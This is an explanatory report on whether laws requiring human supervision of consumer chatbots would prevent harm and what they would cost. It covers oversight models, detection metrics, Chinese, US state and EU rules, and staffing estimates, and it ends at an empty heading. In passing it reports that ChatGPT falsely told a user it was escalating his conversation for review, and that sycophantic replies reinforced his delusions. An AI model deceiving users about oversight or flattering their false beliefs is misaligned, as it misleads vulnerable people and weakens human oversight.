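# Human supervision requirements for consumer AI products: their cost and whether they would prevent harm

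## What would it mean for a person to supervise a consumer chatbot?

A consumer chatbot is a program that members of the public talk to in ordinary language. It writes its replies with a large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text. The best known, OpenAI's ChatGPT, has more than 900 million users. People use these products for homework and office work, and also for help with loneliness and illness. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which 16% of US adults said they had used AI for social companionship and 24% said they had used chatbots for mental health. A companion chatbot is any chatbot that people use for continuing, emotionally personal conversation, whether or not its maker built it for that.

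Nearly all conversations with consumer chatbots happen with no other person present. In 2024 and 2025 the press reported the suicides of teenagers who had been using chatbots, including Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, and Adam Raine, aged 16. Lawsuits, laws and proposals followed. Some of the laws and proposals would require a person to watch, approve or step into conversations, while others would keep chatbots from some groups or from the public entirely.

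"Human supervision" can mean several different jobs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system and intervene when there is a risk to reduce. It judges effectiveness by whether harms become rarer or less severe, so a company could employ a thousand reviewers and still have ineffective oversight. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) makes the related point that someone who can only observe a system cannot stop it from causing harm.

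### The path of one message

Suppose a user types a sentence to ChatGPT late at night. OpenAI has published enough about its systems to trace roughly what follows.

1. Classifiers, which are programs that sort content into categories such as self-harm, assess the message in real time, according to OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025).
2. A router chooses which model will answer. If the message touches on something sensitive, the router may switch to a model better suited to it. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that this happens message by message.
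3. The model writes a reply. Classifiers check that too, and the system automatically blocks some replies that break its safety rules, as OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) explains.
4. The user reads the reply.
5. Monitoring software looks for signs of danger in conversations and accounts. Trained staff read what it flags, a process set out in OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026).
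6. Some time later, somebody may read the conversation for a different purpose, such as improving the model.

So software alone handles everything up to the moment the user reads the reply. A rule could put a person in at four places.

The most demanding option is to have a person approve, change or stop each of the model's replies before it is sent. This is known as having a human in the loop. The reviewer can stop a harmful reply from reaching the user, but the user has to wait for every answer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls this the strongest and slowest kind of control, and warns that it turns into rubber-stamping when the volume is high.

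A person could instead watch live as the chatbot answers by itself, and step in when needed. This person is called a human on the loop. In a human takeover, the watcher replaces the chatbot for the rest of the conversation. The watcher may be too late to stop a harmful reply but still in time to stop the next one. Staying attentive would be hard because most chatbot conversations are uneventful, and Gaube and colleagues note that people are poorly suited to long stretches of passive monitoring.

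OpenAI already uses flagged review, in which software screens all conversations and passes the suspicious ones to a person. This makes the reading manageable, but no one reviews the dangerous conversations that the software misses.

Finally, people can audit samples of conversations afterwards. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real prompts, sometimes whole conversations, and rate the chatbot's replies. The contractors do not see usernames. Internal documents show them training ChatGPT to flatter users less, so their work may well make later replies safer. But this is oversight of the product, and it is a poor way to reach the person whose conversation they are reading.

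### Who the person could be

A reviewer at OpenAI sees the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and relevant patterns of behaviour over time. The reviewer can dismiss the case or escalate it for deeper investigation, and the company can ban the user. If staff conclude that there is an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI notifies the police. In describing the job, OpenAI doesn't mention any power to correct a reply or join the conversation.

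A licensed professional, such as a psychologist or a doctor, could fill any of the same positions and would bring clinical judgement to it, but their options would depend on the position. A clinician who is treating the user can telephone them, change the treatment or arrange urgent care, but one who advises a company on difficult cases, as mental health experts do at OpenAI, has no patient in the ordinary sense. In August 2025 OpenAI was considering a network of licensed professionals whom people could reach through ChatGPT, which would be closer to referral than to supervision.

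Parents know the child and may be in the next room, but they see very little. A parent can link an account to a teenager's and change the teenager's settings but cannot read the conversations. In rare cases, when software and trained reviewers detect signs of acute distress, OpenAI may send the parent an alert with only the information needed to support the teenager's safety. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a similar option for adults, who can name a friend or relative to be notified. A small team reviews each case before the system sends a notice, which gives the general reason for concern but no transcript. OpenAI's help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* warns that the feature is not an emergency service or a crisis response system.

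The remaining possible supervisor is the user, who sees every word as it arrives and can close the window at any time. Workplace guidance often treats the user as the human in the loop. In *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, Helming and Marsh found that such guidance for governments and politicians often tells people to check a chatbot's output without telling them what to look for beyond factual errors and obvious bias. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) distinguishes a system's user from its oversight personnel. Gaube and colleagues treat these as roles, so one person can hold both.

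Whether that works seems to depend on the harm. A user can check a train time, but one who has come to believe, over three weeks of conversation, that the chatbot is conscious and in love with them is badly placed to check that belief. Sterz and colleagues list four things an overseer needs: the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and the right intentions. The deluded user has the power to change the outcome but may no longer understand the situation. The parent has the right intentions but has to wait for an alert. The contractor rating anonymous replies can see the danger but has no obvious way to reach the user.

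### One bad answer, or a month of them

Some harms come from a single reply. If a chatbot gives instructions for self-harm, a reviewer can see the problem by reading that one message and remove it by blocking the message.

Other harms develop over many messages. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, analysed more than a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and a man named Allan Brooks. Over nearly a month, the replies built up his belief that the fate of the world was in his hands and that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet. OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag the chatbot's messages in these transcripts, so software could have detected the problem. When Brooks tried to report what had happened, ChatGPT falsely assured him that it was escalating the conversation for review inside OpenAI, which shows that a user can wrongly believe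 a person is watching.

Moore and colleagues studied 391,562 messages from the conversations of 19 users who reported psychological harm from chatbots. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy (flattering and agreeing with the user), so a reviewer who read one such message would have found it much like those around it. Crisis protocols, which are providers' set procedures for acute danger, usually look for explicit suicidal thoughts. These appeared in only 69 validated user messages, while 15.5% of user messages showed delusional thinking. Because all the users had already reported harm, the study can't show how common such conversations are. It does give an idea of how much reading supervision would involve, since the researchers could not annotate all the messages by hand. They used a language model instead and checked 560 of its annotations against their own.

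A supervisor can, to some extent, judge a long conversation by scoring its messages separately and adding up the scores. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) covers 6,237 chatbot replies in 705 conversations and finds that a warning sign in one reply tends to recur in the next and to appear alongside other signs. One detection is not sufficient evidence of psychological harm, but a run of them shows a pattern. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), average scores for separate exchanges closely tracked the scores for whole conversations.

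The same paper concedes that this method misses how earlier messages change the meaning of later ones. A question about a building's height looks harmless until one reads what the user wrote the night before, possibly in a different chat. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a partial remedy in which a model writes short "safety summaries" of earlier warning signs, which the system keeps for a limited time and uses in later conversations. A human reviewer needs the same background and time to read it.

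It can also be unclear when the person should have stepped in. For *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026), a clinical team marked where risk began in a set of conversations. When at least two annotators agreed that a conversation contained risk, they chose the same turn in 61.3% of cases. The paper also tests safety software, whose results matched the annotators' almost perfectly on whether a conversation contained risk, but less closely on the turn where it began. A rule that requires intervention "when danger appears" therefore leaves much to judgement, even for specialists reading without time pressure.

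### Measuring a detector

Five terms recur in the evidence on supervision, and most are easiest to explain with an invented example. Suppose a million conversations take place in a day and 1,000 of them are dangerous. The *base rate*, the share of screened conversations that are dangerous, is one in 1,000.

Software flags 900 of the 1,000 dangerous conversations, so its *sensitivity*, the share of dangerous conversations it catches, is 90%. It also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless conversations, which is a *false positive rate* of 1%. The reviewers now have 10,890 conversations to read, of which 900, or about 8%, are dangerous. This share is called the *positive predictive value*.

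People often confuse the false positive rate with the share of alarms that are false. Here the false positive rate is 1%, but 92% of the alarms are false because harmless conversations far outnumber dangerous ones. If dangerous conversations were ten times rarer and the software performed the same, the positive predictive value would drop to about 0.9%. Sensitivity also applies to human reviewers, so a reviewer who recognises 60 of every 100 dangerous conversations has a sensitivity of 60%.

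*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. A reviewer may trust a "low risk" label, or assume a reply is safe because it is fluent and kind. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes an experiment in which people who saw a model's score while making decisions anchored on it, and their decisions became no more accurate.

### The chain from a rule to a prevented harm

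Take a conversation that would end in serious harm if nobody intervened. Supervision prevents that harm only if the conversation reaches a person in time, the person recognises the danger, and what the person then does helps. As a formula:

P(harm prevented) = P(reaches a person in time) × P(person recognises the danger, given that it reached them in time) × P(action helps, given that it reached them in time and they recognised the danger)

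In an invented example, 80% of 1,000 such conversations reach a reviewer in time, which is 800. The reviewers recognise the danger in 60% of those, or 480, and their action averts the harm in 30% of those, or 144. Supervision therefore prevents about one harm in seven, even though two of the three rates are fairly high.

The result can't exceed the smallest of the three numbers. If the chance that the action helps is 0.3, flawless software and reviewers would still prevent only 30% of the harm. Raising the chance of reaching a person from 0.8 to 1 increases the product to 0.18, while doubling the chance that the action helps increases it to 0.288. A rule that specifies how many people must watch, but not what they may do, could direct spending to the wrong step.

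The word "given" means that reviewers need to be tested on the conversations that software flags. Those are probably the more blatant ones, and reviewers may find them easier to judge than dangerous conversations in general. A test on some other mixture of cases would give the wrong figure to multiply by.

Each kind of supervision has its own weak point:

- With approval before sending, every reply reaches a person in time by design. The strain falls on recognition, because somebody has to read an enormous number of harmless replies with care.
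- With flagged review, the chance of reaching a person in time is the software's sensitivity multiplied by the chance that somebody opens the case soon enough. OpenAI aims to review Trusted Contact cases in under an hour. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing material.
- With audits, if people read one conversation in 1,000 at random, the chance of reaching a person is at most 0.001, and most of those readings come too late for the user.

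Whether an intervention helps depends on which actions the overseer can take. Gaube and colleagues ask whether the overseer is able to act and whether there is an action that fits the situation. A reviewer who can only close an account may fully understand that a user is suicidal but have no useful way to respond.

Harm that builds over a month of conversation offers more than one chance to catch it. If ten separate reviews each had the hypothetical 0.144 chance of success, and the chances were independent, at least one would succeed about 79% of the time. But the chances are unlikely to be independent, because software that misses a pattern once will probably miss it again, and a reviewer who has already cleared a user may be quicker to do so again.

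The formula also counts only harms prevented in the supervised conversation. It leaves out any improvements audits bring to later versions of the model and any harm the supervision itself causes, such as a needless police visit or a user who stops confiding in anyone after learning that strangers read the chats. These effects should be counted separately.

Real numbers will be available only if companies publish them. In *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms*, published by the research institute Data & Society, Oduro (2026) recommends that companies report false positives, false negatives and the time it takes to hand a user over to human help. Those figures would largely measure whether conversations reach a person in time, and partly measure recognition. To know whether the action helped, somebody would also have to find out what happened to the user afterwards.

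## Which laws and proposals require human supervision?

Very few rules require a person to do anything at a particular moment in a chatbot conversation. A Chinese draft of December 2025 would have required a person to take over the chat when a user clearly raised suicide or self-harm, but regulators removed that requirement from the final text. A California bill would have required a licensed professional to approve some of what AI does in psychotherapy, but the governor vetoed it. Most of the laws that did pass require a company to have a procedure, which software can usually carry out.

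### China's human takeover

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published its draft on 27 December 2025 and took comments until 25 January 2026. The draft covered AI products that imitate human personality, thinking and communication, and interact emotionally with people. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) says these include AI companions, personalised virtual assistants and interactive chatbots.

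Article 11 of the draft, which the regulator published as *国家互联网信息办公室就《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见* (2025), had three levels of response:

1. If a user showed extreme emotion or addiction, the provider had to take "necessary measures" to intervene.
2. If the conversation showed a high-risk tendency that threatened the user's life, health or property, the provider had to send comforting words and encourage the user to seek help. It had to prepare templates for these replies in advance, and offer a route to professional help.
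3. If the user explicitly proposed suicide or self-harm, the draft required 由人工接管对话, "a human takes over the conversation". The provider also had to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact promptly.

Only the third level required a person, and its trigger was narrow. A person would have stepped in if a user announced a plan to die that night, but a user who wrote that they no longer saw the point of anything would probably have received a template response. The draft didn't specify who the person should be, what training they needed or how quickly they had to join the chat. It also didn't require the company to warn users that a stranger might join.

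It did include a way of checking, since Article 22 required providers to cover their human takeovers in the safety assessments they file with provincial regulators. Regulators would therefore have received some of the information that Oduro wants American companies to publish.

In *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them* (2026), Singer and Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, call the takeover "a striking and logistically complicated requirement". They also cite Jeremy Daum, a scholar of Chinese law, who pointed out that the sudden appearance of another person in a sensitive conversation the user thought was private could make the problem worse.

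Daum's criticism is about whether the takeover helps the user, so it would hold even if the software never missed a case and the staff were excellent. Its strength seems to depend on how much the takeover surprises the user. A company could soften the shock by explaining the takeover at sign-up or by asking the user's permission before a person joins, though a warning at sign-up might also lead some people to hide suicidal thoughts from the chatbot. Daum is predicting how people would react, and researchers could test that prediction by comparing announced takeovers with unannounced ones.

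Five Chinese agencies issued the final measures on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. They no longer require a human takeover. According to the Japanese translation published by City-Yuwa, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), Article 13 requires a provider to intervene with "necessary measures", such as providing assistance, when it finds that a user's life is clearly in danger. The provider must also promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. If the user shows extreme emotion but is not in such danger, the provider must generate calming content and encourage the user to seek help.

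Several related provisions changed too:

- The duty to intervene and contact somebody now also applies when a user is suffering, or has already suffered, a major loss of property.
- The draft required guardian or emergency contact details at registration only for minors and elderly users. Article 12 of the final text extends this to users generally.
- The safety assessment no longer mentions human takeovers. It covers how the provider identifies users in extreme situations, responds to emergencies and manages interventions.
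- The draft would have had providers restrict or suspend service to users who presented a major safety hazard, and report to the authorities. The corresponding article now concerns hazards in the service itself and contains no duty to report.

The regulators dropped the requirement for a stranger to intervene in the chat and widened the duty to contact someone who knows the user. They gave no reason in the measures. Daum's objection, the cost of staffing and lobbying by companies could each explain the change.

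Part of Daum's worry still applies to the final version. If a user confides in a chatbot because they can't talk to their parents, the company may call those parents. But a parent can sit with the user or take them to hospital, which an employee in a chat window can't do.

Lawyers differ on how strict the contact duty is. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) says companies must intervene and promptly contact the guardian or emergency contact. In *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (2026), 段, 王 and colleagues at the Chinese firm Han Kun write that providers contact these people "when necessary". Article 13 has no such qualification in City-Yuwa's translation, so the stricter reading looks right. The difference affects staffing, because under Han Kun's reading a person or program has to judge whether contact is necessary in each case.

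Software could probably do everything Article 13 requires, since the article puts its duties on the provider and mentions no employee. A program could detect the danger, display sources of help and send a text message to the emergency contact. Article 9 does require providers to have staff, as well as content-management technology, suited to the type and size of their service and to its users. But it doesn't set a number of staff or require them to do anything in a particular conversation.

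A technical standard could still fill this in. Singer and Sheehan explain that Chinese regulators often write general requirements and leave the details to standards bodies. By February 2026 the national cybersecurity standards committee had called for submissions on a standard to accompany these measures. The committee had to decide, among other issues, when an AI system counts as engaging in an "emotional interaction". Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar on the committee, proposed that the rules cover any dialogue that meets at least two of three criteria: the system actively recognises emotions, the results affect its replies, and it shows a "structured empathetic style".

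The number of conversations the crisis duty covers depends on that definition. The final measures apply only to continuing emotional interaction, and they exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research tools that don't involve it. Doubao, a general assistant from ByteDance, had roughly 345 million monthly users in March 2026, according to Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026). ByteDance and other large companies responded to the measures by removing custom personas but kept their general assistants running. Yet people can come to confide in a writing assistant, as Just Security points out. The measures may not cover a person who tells a general assistant about their despair, or at least nobody has clarified whether they do.

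The fines are small. Where no other law sets a penalty, a provider that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. If the violation endangers life or health and harm results, the fine is 100,000 to 200,000 yuan (about US$15,000 to $30,000, according to Latham & Watkins). Even a small team on duty around the clock would probably cost more per year than these fines. The authorities can also order a service to stop, which a large company presumably fears far more.

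### California's SB 903

SB 903 would have required a licensed professional's approval, which could take far more human work than having a person take over only in emergencies. State senator Steve Padilla introduced the bill in January 2026, and fellow Democrats Dawn Addis, Josh Lowenthal, Gail Pellerin and Susan Rubio sponsored it.

The bill's first version was closer to a ban. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *SB 903* (2026), it would have prohibited anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional conducted it. It would also have prohibited licensed professionals from allowing AI to make "independent therapeutic decisions".

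Amendments then replaced the general ban on offering therapy without a licensed professional with a narrower ban on advertising psychotherapy provided by a companion chatbot. Licensed professionals still could not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, and the amendments also barred them from letting it detect emotions or mental states. There was no exception for work that a professional had checked.

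The exception was added while the bill was in the Assembly, the lower house. The final version would have prohibited any "individual, corporation, or entity" from allowing AI to do these things "without review and approval by a licensed professional". The change extended the rule to companies as well as therapists, but it also allowed AI to take part in therapeutic decisions if a professional reviewed and approved them.

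Suppose an app sold as AI psychotherapy is about to advise a user with panic attacks to start spending time in crowded shops. That is plausibly a therapeutic decision, so a licensed professional would have had to approve it. This requirement puts a human in the loop, though perhaps not for every message, since a greeting or a question about the user's week involves no such decision. An app that sent a few recommendations a week could have held them for a therapist to review, but one that gave advice in every reply would have had to make its users wait.

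The wording on detecting mental states is harder to apply. A chatbot that infers from a message that the user is frightened, and answers more gently, has arguably detected an emotion. If a professional had to approve each inference, live conversation would be nearly impossible. The official summary includes the phrase "as specified", so the practical burden would have depended on the bill's detailed provisions and on how the licensing boards enforcing it interpreted them.

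There is also some tension with SB 243, an existing California law on companion chatbots. It requires a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, which an operator can hardly follow without detecting those thoughts. A company that used a companion chatbot within a psychotherapy service would have had to work out what it could detect automatically.

SB 903 applied to AI used "in connection with providing or facilitating psychotherapy services". A general chatbot that does not claim to offer psychotherapy would probably have fallen outside it, even if thousands of people discussed their depression with it every day. So the bill required intensive supervision for only a fairly small set of products. Companies could have avoided that supervision by describing their products differently, unless the boards read "facilitating" broadly.

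According to the roll calls in LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026), the Senate passed SB 903 by 39 votes to 0 on 19 May, and the Assembly passed it by 74 to 1 on 30 August. The Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments the next day by 40 to 0. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September 2026. LegiScan's last entry lists the veto as awaiting consideration in the Senate. An override needs two-thirds of each house, and both had passed the bill with far more than that.

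### State laws on AI therapy

Illinois already has a law much like the first version of SB 903. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, bars anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The act then forbids the professional to let AI do any of the following:

- make independent therapeutic decisions
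- interact directly with clients in any form of therapeutic communication
- generate recommendations or treatment plans "without review and approval by the licensed professional"
- detect emotions or mental states

Under the Illinois act, a therapist may use software to draft recommendations and treatment plans, but must read and approve them. The therapist may not let a chatbot conduct therapy with a client, however closely they watch it. For live conversation, the act therefore works as a sale restriction, a rule that keeps a product from the public.

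This is also the main difference from California's SB 903, which in its final form appears to have allowed a supervised chatbot. If supervised AI therapy turned out to work well, a company could have offered it under SB 903 but not under the Illinois act.

The Illinois act exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help material that does not claim to be therapy. Violations can cost up to $10,000 each. As in California, how much the law covers depends largely on whether a general chatbot that comforts a distressed user is offering therapy or just answering questions.

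Nevada's AB 406, also from 2025, mostly regulates what companies claim and build. A company may not represent that its AI can provide professional mental health care. It also may not supply a system specifically programmed to do what would count as such care if a person did it. Therapists may use AI for administrative work, such as keeping records, but must check the results themselves. This requires human supervision, but it protects patients from errors in their paperwork and doesn't apply to a teenager's conversations with a companion chatbot.

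Utah's HB 452 is more permissive. It lets companies offer mental health chatbots if they disclose that the user is talking to AI and follow limits on advertising and the use of personal data. A company also gains a legal defence against some claims if it files and follows a written safety policy, which must describe, among other things, how licensed therapists help develop and review the chatbot. This expert oversight of the product could well prevent bad replies, but the law doesn't require therapists to review individual users' conversations.

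*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, by the lawyers Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), lists at least eight state laws devoted to mental health bots: those of Nevada, Utah, Illinois, Delaware, Maine, Tennessee, Rhode Island and Vermont. The total is higher if it includes the several companion chatbot laws that also forbid bots to present themselves as mental health professionals. Counting only outright bans on AI therapy gives a smaller total, since Utah's law permits mental health bots.

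A ban on chatbots posing as therapists doesn't require human supervision. A company can comply by changing its advertising and training the model to say that it isn't a therapist. This may stop some users from trusting the chatbot too much, but it doesn't make someone in danger more likely to reach a person.

New York's S7263, a bill introduced in 2025, would make a chatbot's owner liable if the chatbot gave substantive advice that would count as unlicensed practice if a person gave it, for instance in medicine or law. The owner couldn't avoid liability by telling users that they are talking to a machine. The bill doesn't require a professional to review anything. A cautious company might hire professionals to approve answers, but it would be much cheaper to have the chatbot refuse the questions. People who can't afford a lawyer or a doctor lose the most from such refusals.

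### The twelve companion chatbot laws

By September 2026, twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in effect, and those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. Tobey and colleagues compared all twelve.

Some of these laws cover much more than products sold as companions. In Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska, the definition includes any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction", with exceptions for business uses and other narrow functions. A general assistant could easily meet that definition. The other states mostly limit their laws to bots with humanlike features that sustain a relationship over several interactions.

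All twelve require a crisis protocol. The provider must detect when users express suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer them to crisis or mental health services. Usually a provider may not offer the chatbot in the state without one. Several states extend the protocol to other dangers, such as severe emotional crises, violence towards others and eating disorders.

New York's statute prohibits operators from providing an AI companion unless it "contains a protocol" for detecting and addressing suicidal thoughts, so the protocol is part of the product. It must include a notification that refers the user to crisis services. California's SB 243 also specifies a notification as the way to refer the user. A program that recognises a suicidal message and displays a hotline number appears to satisfy both laws without a person's involvement.

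The people who answer the hotline may be better prepared for the conversation than a chatbot company's employees, but they become involved only if the user calls.

Colorado, Georgia and Oregon also require protocols to include escalation procedures for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis. A procedure could escalate without involving a person, by moving from a hotline number to a more insistent message and then to ending the conversation, although "escalation" suggests passing the case to a human.

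In Oregon, if a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis resources, the AI has to offer "additional intervention", which the provider must design with clinical expertise, as Tobey and colleagues explain. This wording suggests that the AI delivers the intervention, though a clinician may help to design it. Colorado's attorney general published proposed rules on 11 August 2026 that could make that state's duties more specific.

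Going by Tobey and colleagues' comparison, none of the twelve laws clearly requires a human to act during a conversation. The three escalation laws allow a company to use people, and a company might decide that this is the safest way to comply.

Hawaii's law requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal ideation, so it regulates the quality of detection. This might do more good than a vague instruction to escalate, because so much depends on whether the software notices a dangerous conversation at all.

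Most of these protocols are also triggered only by signs of suicide or self-harm. In the chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied, delusional thinking was far more common than explicit suicidal thoughts. Allan Brooks's month-long conversation with ChatGPT would not obviously have triggered such a protocol. A state law that also covers severe emotional crises might have applied, but only if the software had identified an excited and apparently happy man as being in crisis.

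Lawsuits could lead companies to use more human review than the statutes require. Singer and Sheehan note that California relies largely on transparency and on users' right to sue, which lets companies choose their own precautions but makes them liable for damages. The New York and California protocols don't appear to require the human review that OpenAI already carries out, but a company worried about lawsuits may still use it so that it can show a jury that a person checked.

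### Why the EU's oversight rule misses most chatbots

The best-known legal requirement for human oversight is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act. Providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseer should be able to understand the system's limits, notice signs of malfunction, stay aware of automation bias, disregard an output, and stop the system with a button or something similar. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

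These requirements apply only to *high-risk* systems. The act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products, such as many medical devices, or if it serves a listed purpose in a field such as employment, education, policing or access to essential services. Talking to the public is not a listed purpose, so an ordinary consumer chatbot mainly faces the transparency duties in Article 50, which include telling people that they are dealing with a machine.

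One exception is a chatbot whose maker intends it to diagnose or treat depression, which may be a medical device and could be high-risk for that reason. Another is emotion recognition, which is on the high-risk list and which the act defines as inferring emotions from biometric data. A companion that analyses the user's voice for sadness could qualify, but one that infers sadness from typed words would not. This distinction is odd if the concern is emotional dependence, since a typed conversation may be just as intimate.

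Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

段 and colleagues report that members of the European Parliament are pushing to classify AI companions as high-risk, which would bring them under Article 14 of the EU AI Act. It's unclear who would then oversee them. The act was written with organisations in mind, such as an employer that can put a trained member of staff in charge of software that sorts job applications. It does not treat someone who uses a companion for personal purposes as a "deployer" with oversight duties. The job would presumably fall to the company that runs the service, which could argue that a monitoring dashboard and a stop button are enough.

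Article 14 contains one strict rule about human action. When certain systems identify a person biometrically, nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with some exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. The rule shows that EU legislators can require human approval, but they have not required it for conversations.

The table sets out what each rule would have a person do.

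| Rule | Trigger | Required human act | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 903 | AI makes therapeutic decisions or detects mental states in psychotherapy services | A licensed professional reviews and approves | Vetoed 30 September 2026 |
| Illinois therapy act | AI generates recommendations or a treatment plan | A licensed professional reviews and approves; AI may not conduct therapy with clients | In force since August 2025 |
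| China, draft Article 11 | User explicitly proposes suicide or self-harm | A person takes over the conversation | Dropped from the final text |
| Nevada AB 406 | Therapist uses AI for administrative work | The therapist checks the results | In force since July 2025 |
| Utah HB 452 | Company seeks the legal defence | Therapists take part in development and review | In force since May 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | A high-risk system is in use | Assigned people oversee it and can stop it; most consumer chatbots are outside the rule | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
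| China, final Article 13 | User is clearly in a life-threatening state or suffers a major property loss | None named; the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact | In force since 15 July 2026 |
| Companion laws of Colorado, Georgia and Oregon | Repeated or severe signs of crisis | None clearly named; the protocol must include escalation | Effective in 2027 |
| The other nine companion laws | User expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm | None; the provider must refer the user to crisis services | In force in New York, California and Hawaii; the rest in 2027 |
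| New York S7263 | Chatbot gives advice that requires a licence | None; the owner is liable | Introduced in 2025 |

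## What would it cost to have people read every conversation?

None of the laws described above requires companies to have people read every conversation. The cost is still worth estimating because most narrower kinds of supervision would cost a fraction as much. Under middling assumptions, reading every conversation on ChatGPT alone would take about 8.6 million reviewers, whose wages would total $39 billion a year at Kenyan pay or $268 billion at American pay.

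### How much there is to read

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that users on ChatGPT's consumer plans sent 2.627 billion messages a day in late June 2025, almost six times as many as a year earlier. The count leaves out ChatGPT's replies. ChatGPT normally answers each message, so reviewers would have had to read about 2.6 billion messages a day and about as many replies.

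In July 2025, 700 million ChatGPT users were sending 18 billion messages a week, or about 3.7 each per day. Schwartz (2026), in *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*, quotes OpenAI's Adam Fry as saying that ChatGPT grew from one billion users to 1.2 billion in two months. At the same rate per user, 1.2 billion users would send 4.4 billion messages a day.

That figure could be too high or too low. If Fry was counting monthly ChatGPT users rather than weekly ones, it is too high. But Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* reports that messages grew faster than users between June 2024 and June 2025. If that continued, the figure is too low.

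### From messages to wages

Three formulas turn messages into staff and money:

- Reading hours per day = messages per day × seconds per exchange ÷ 3,600
- Staff = reading hours per day ÷ productive hours per shift × 7/5
- Yearly wages = reading hours per day ÷ productive hours per shift × paid hours per shift × 365 × hourly wage

The 7/5 is there because the chatbot runs seven days a week and a full-time employee works five. Suppose an employee reads for six hours of an eight-hour paid shift and spends the other two on breaks and meetings.

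Reading 4.4 billion exchanges every day at 30 seconds each would take 36.7 million hours, or 6.1 million shifts. Covering those shifts seven days a week would take 8.6 million people, nearly the population of Switzerland, before allowing for holidays or illness. The employer would pay for 17.8 billion hours a year.

The 30 seconds is a guess, and probably a low one. Someone reading at 250 words a minute, a fairly ordinary speed, could get through only 125 words of message and reply combined in that time, with none left to think. One long conversation, between Allan Brooks and ChatGPT, ran to more than a million words, which would take one person about 67 hours to read once at that speed.

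Pay varies even more than reading time. *Facebook Content Moderators in Kenya To Receive Pay Rise* (Perrigo, 2022) reports that a raise brought the lowest-paid Facebook moderators at the outsourcing company Sama to about $2.20 an hour after tax. WIRED's *Meta eyes a moderation partner with traumatizing working conditions* puts moderators' pay at close to $2 an hour in India and $15 in the United States. The American figure dates from 2019, so a company hiring there today would presumably pay more.

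Some outsourced workers earn far less than Sama's did. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (TBIJ, 2025) found that outsourced Meta moderators in Ghana had a base wage of £65 a month, or around 37 pence an hour for full-time work. Their employer, Teleperformance, told TBIJ that base pay was more than double the minimum wage, which could be true even at £65 a month.

The table uses the Kenyan and American rates for three sets of assumptions.

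| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages per day | 2.6 billion | 4.4 billion | 6.6 billion |
| Seconds per exchange | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| Reading hours per day | 7.2 million | 36.7 million | 110 million |
| Staff | 1.7 million | 8.6 million | 25.7 million |
| Yearly wages at $2.20 an hour | $7.7 billion | $39 billion | $118 billion |
| Yearly wages at $15 an hour | $53 billion | $268 billion | $803 billion |

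The low case assumes that message volume stays at its June 2025 level and that the reviewer has time to read only about 40 words, so it gives the cost of skimming. The high case assumes that the average user now sends 50% more messages than in 2025. That is at least possible, since OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start.

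### Could OpenAI pay for it?

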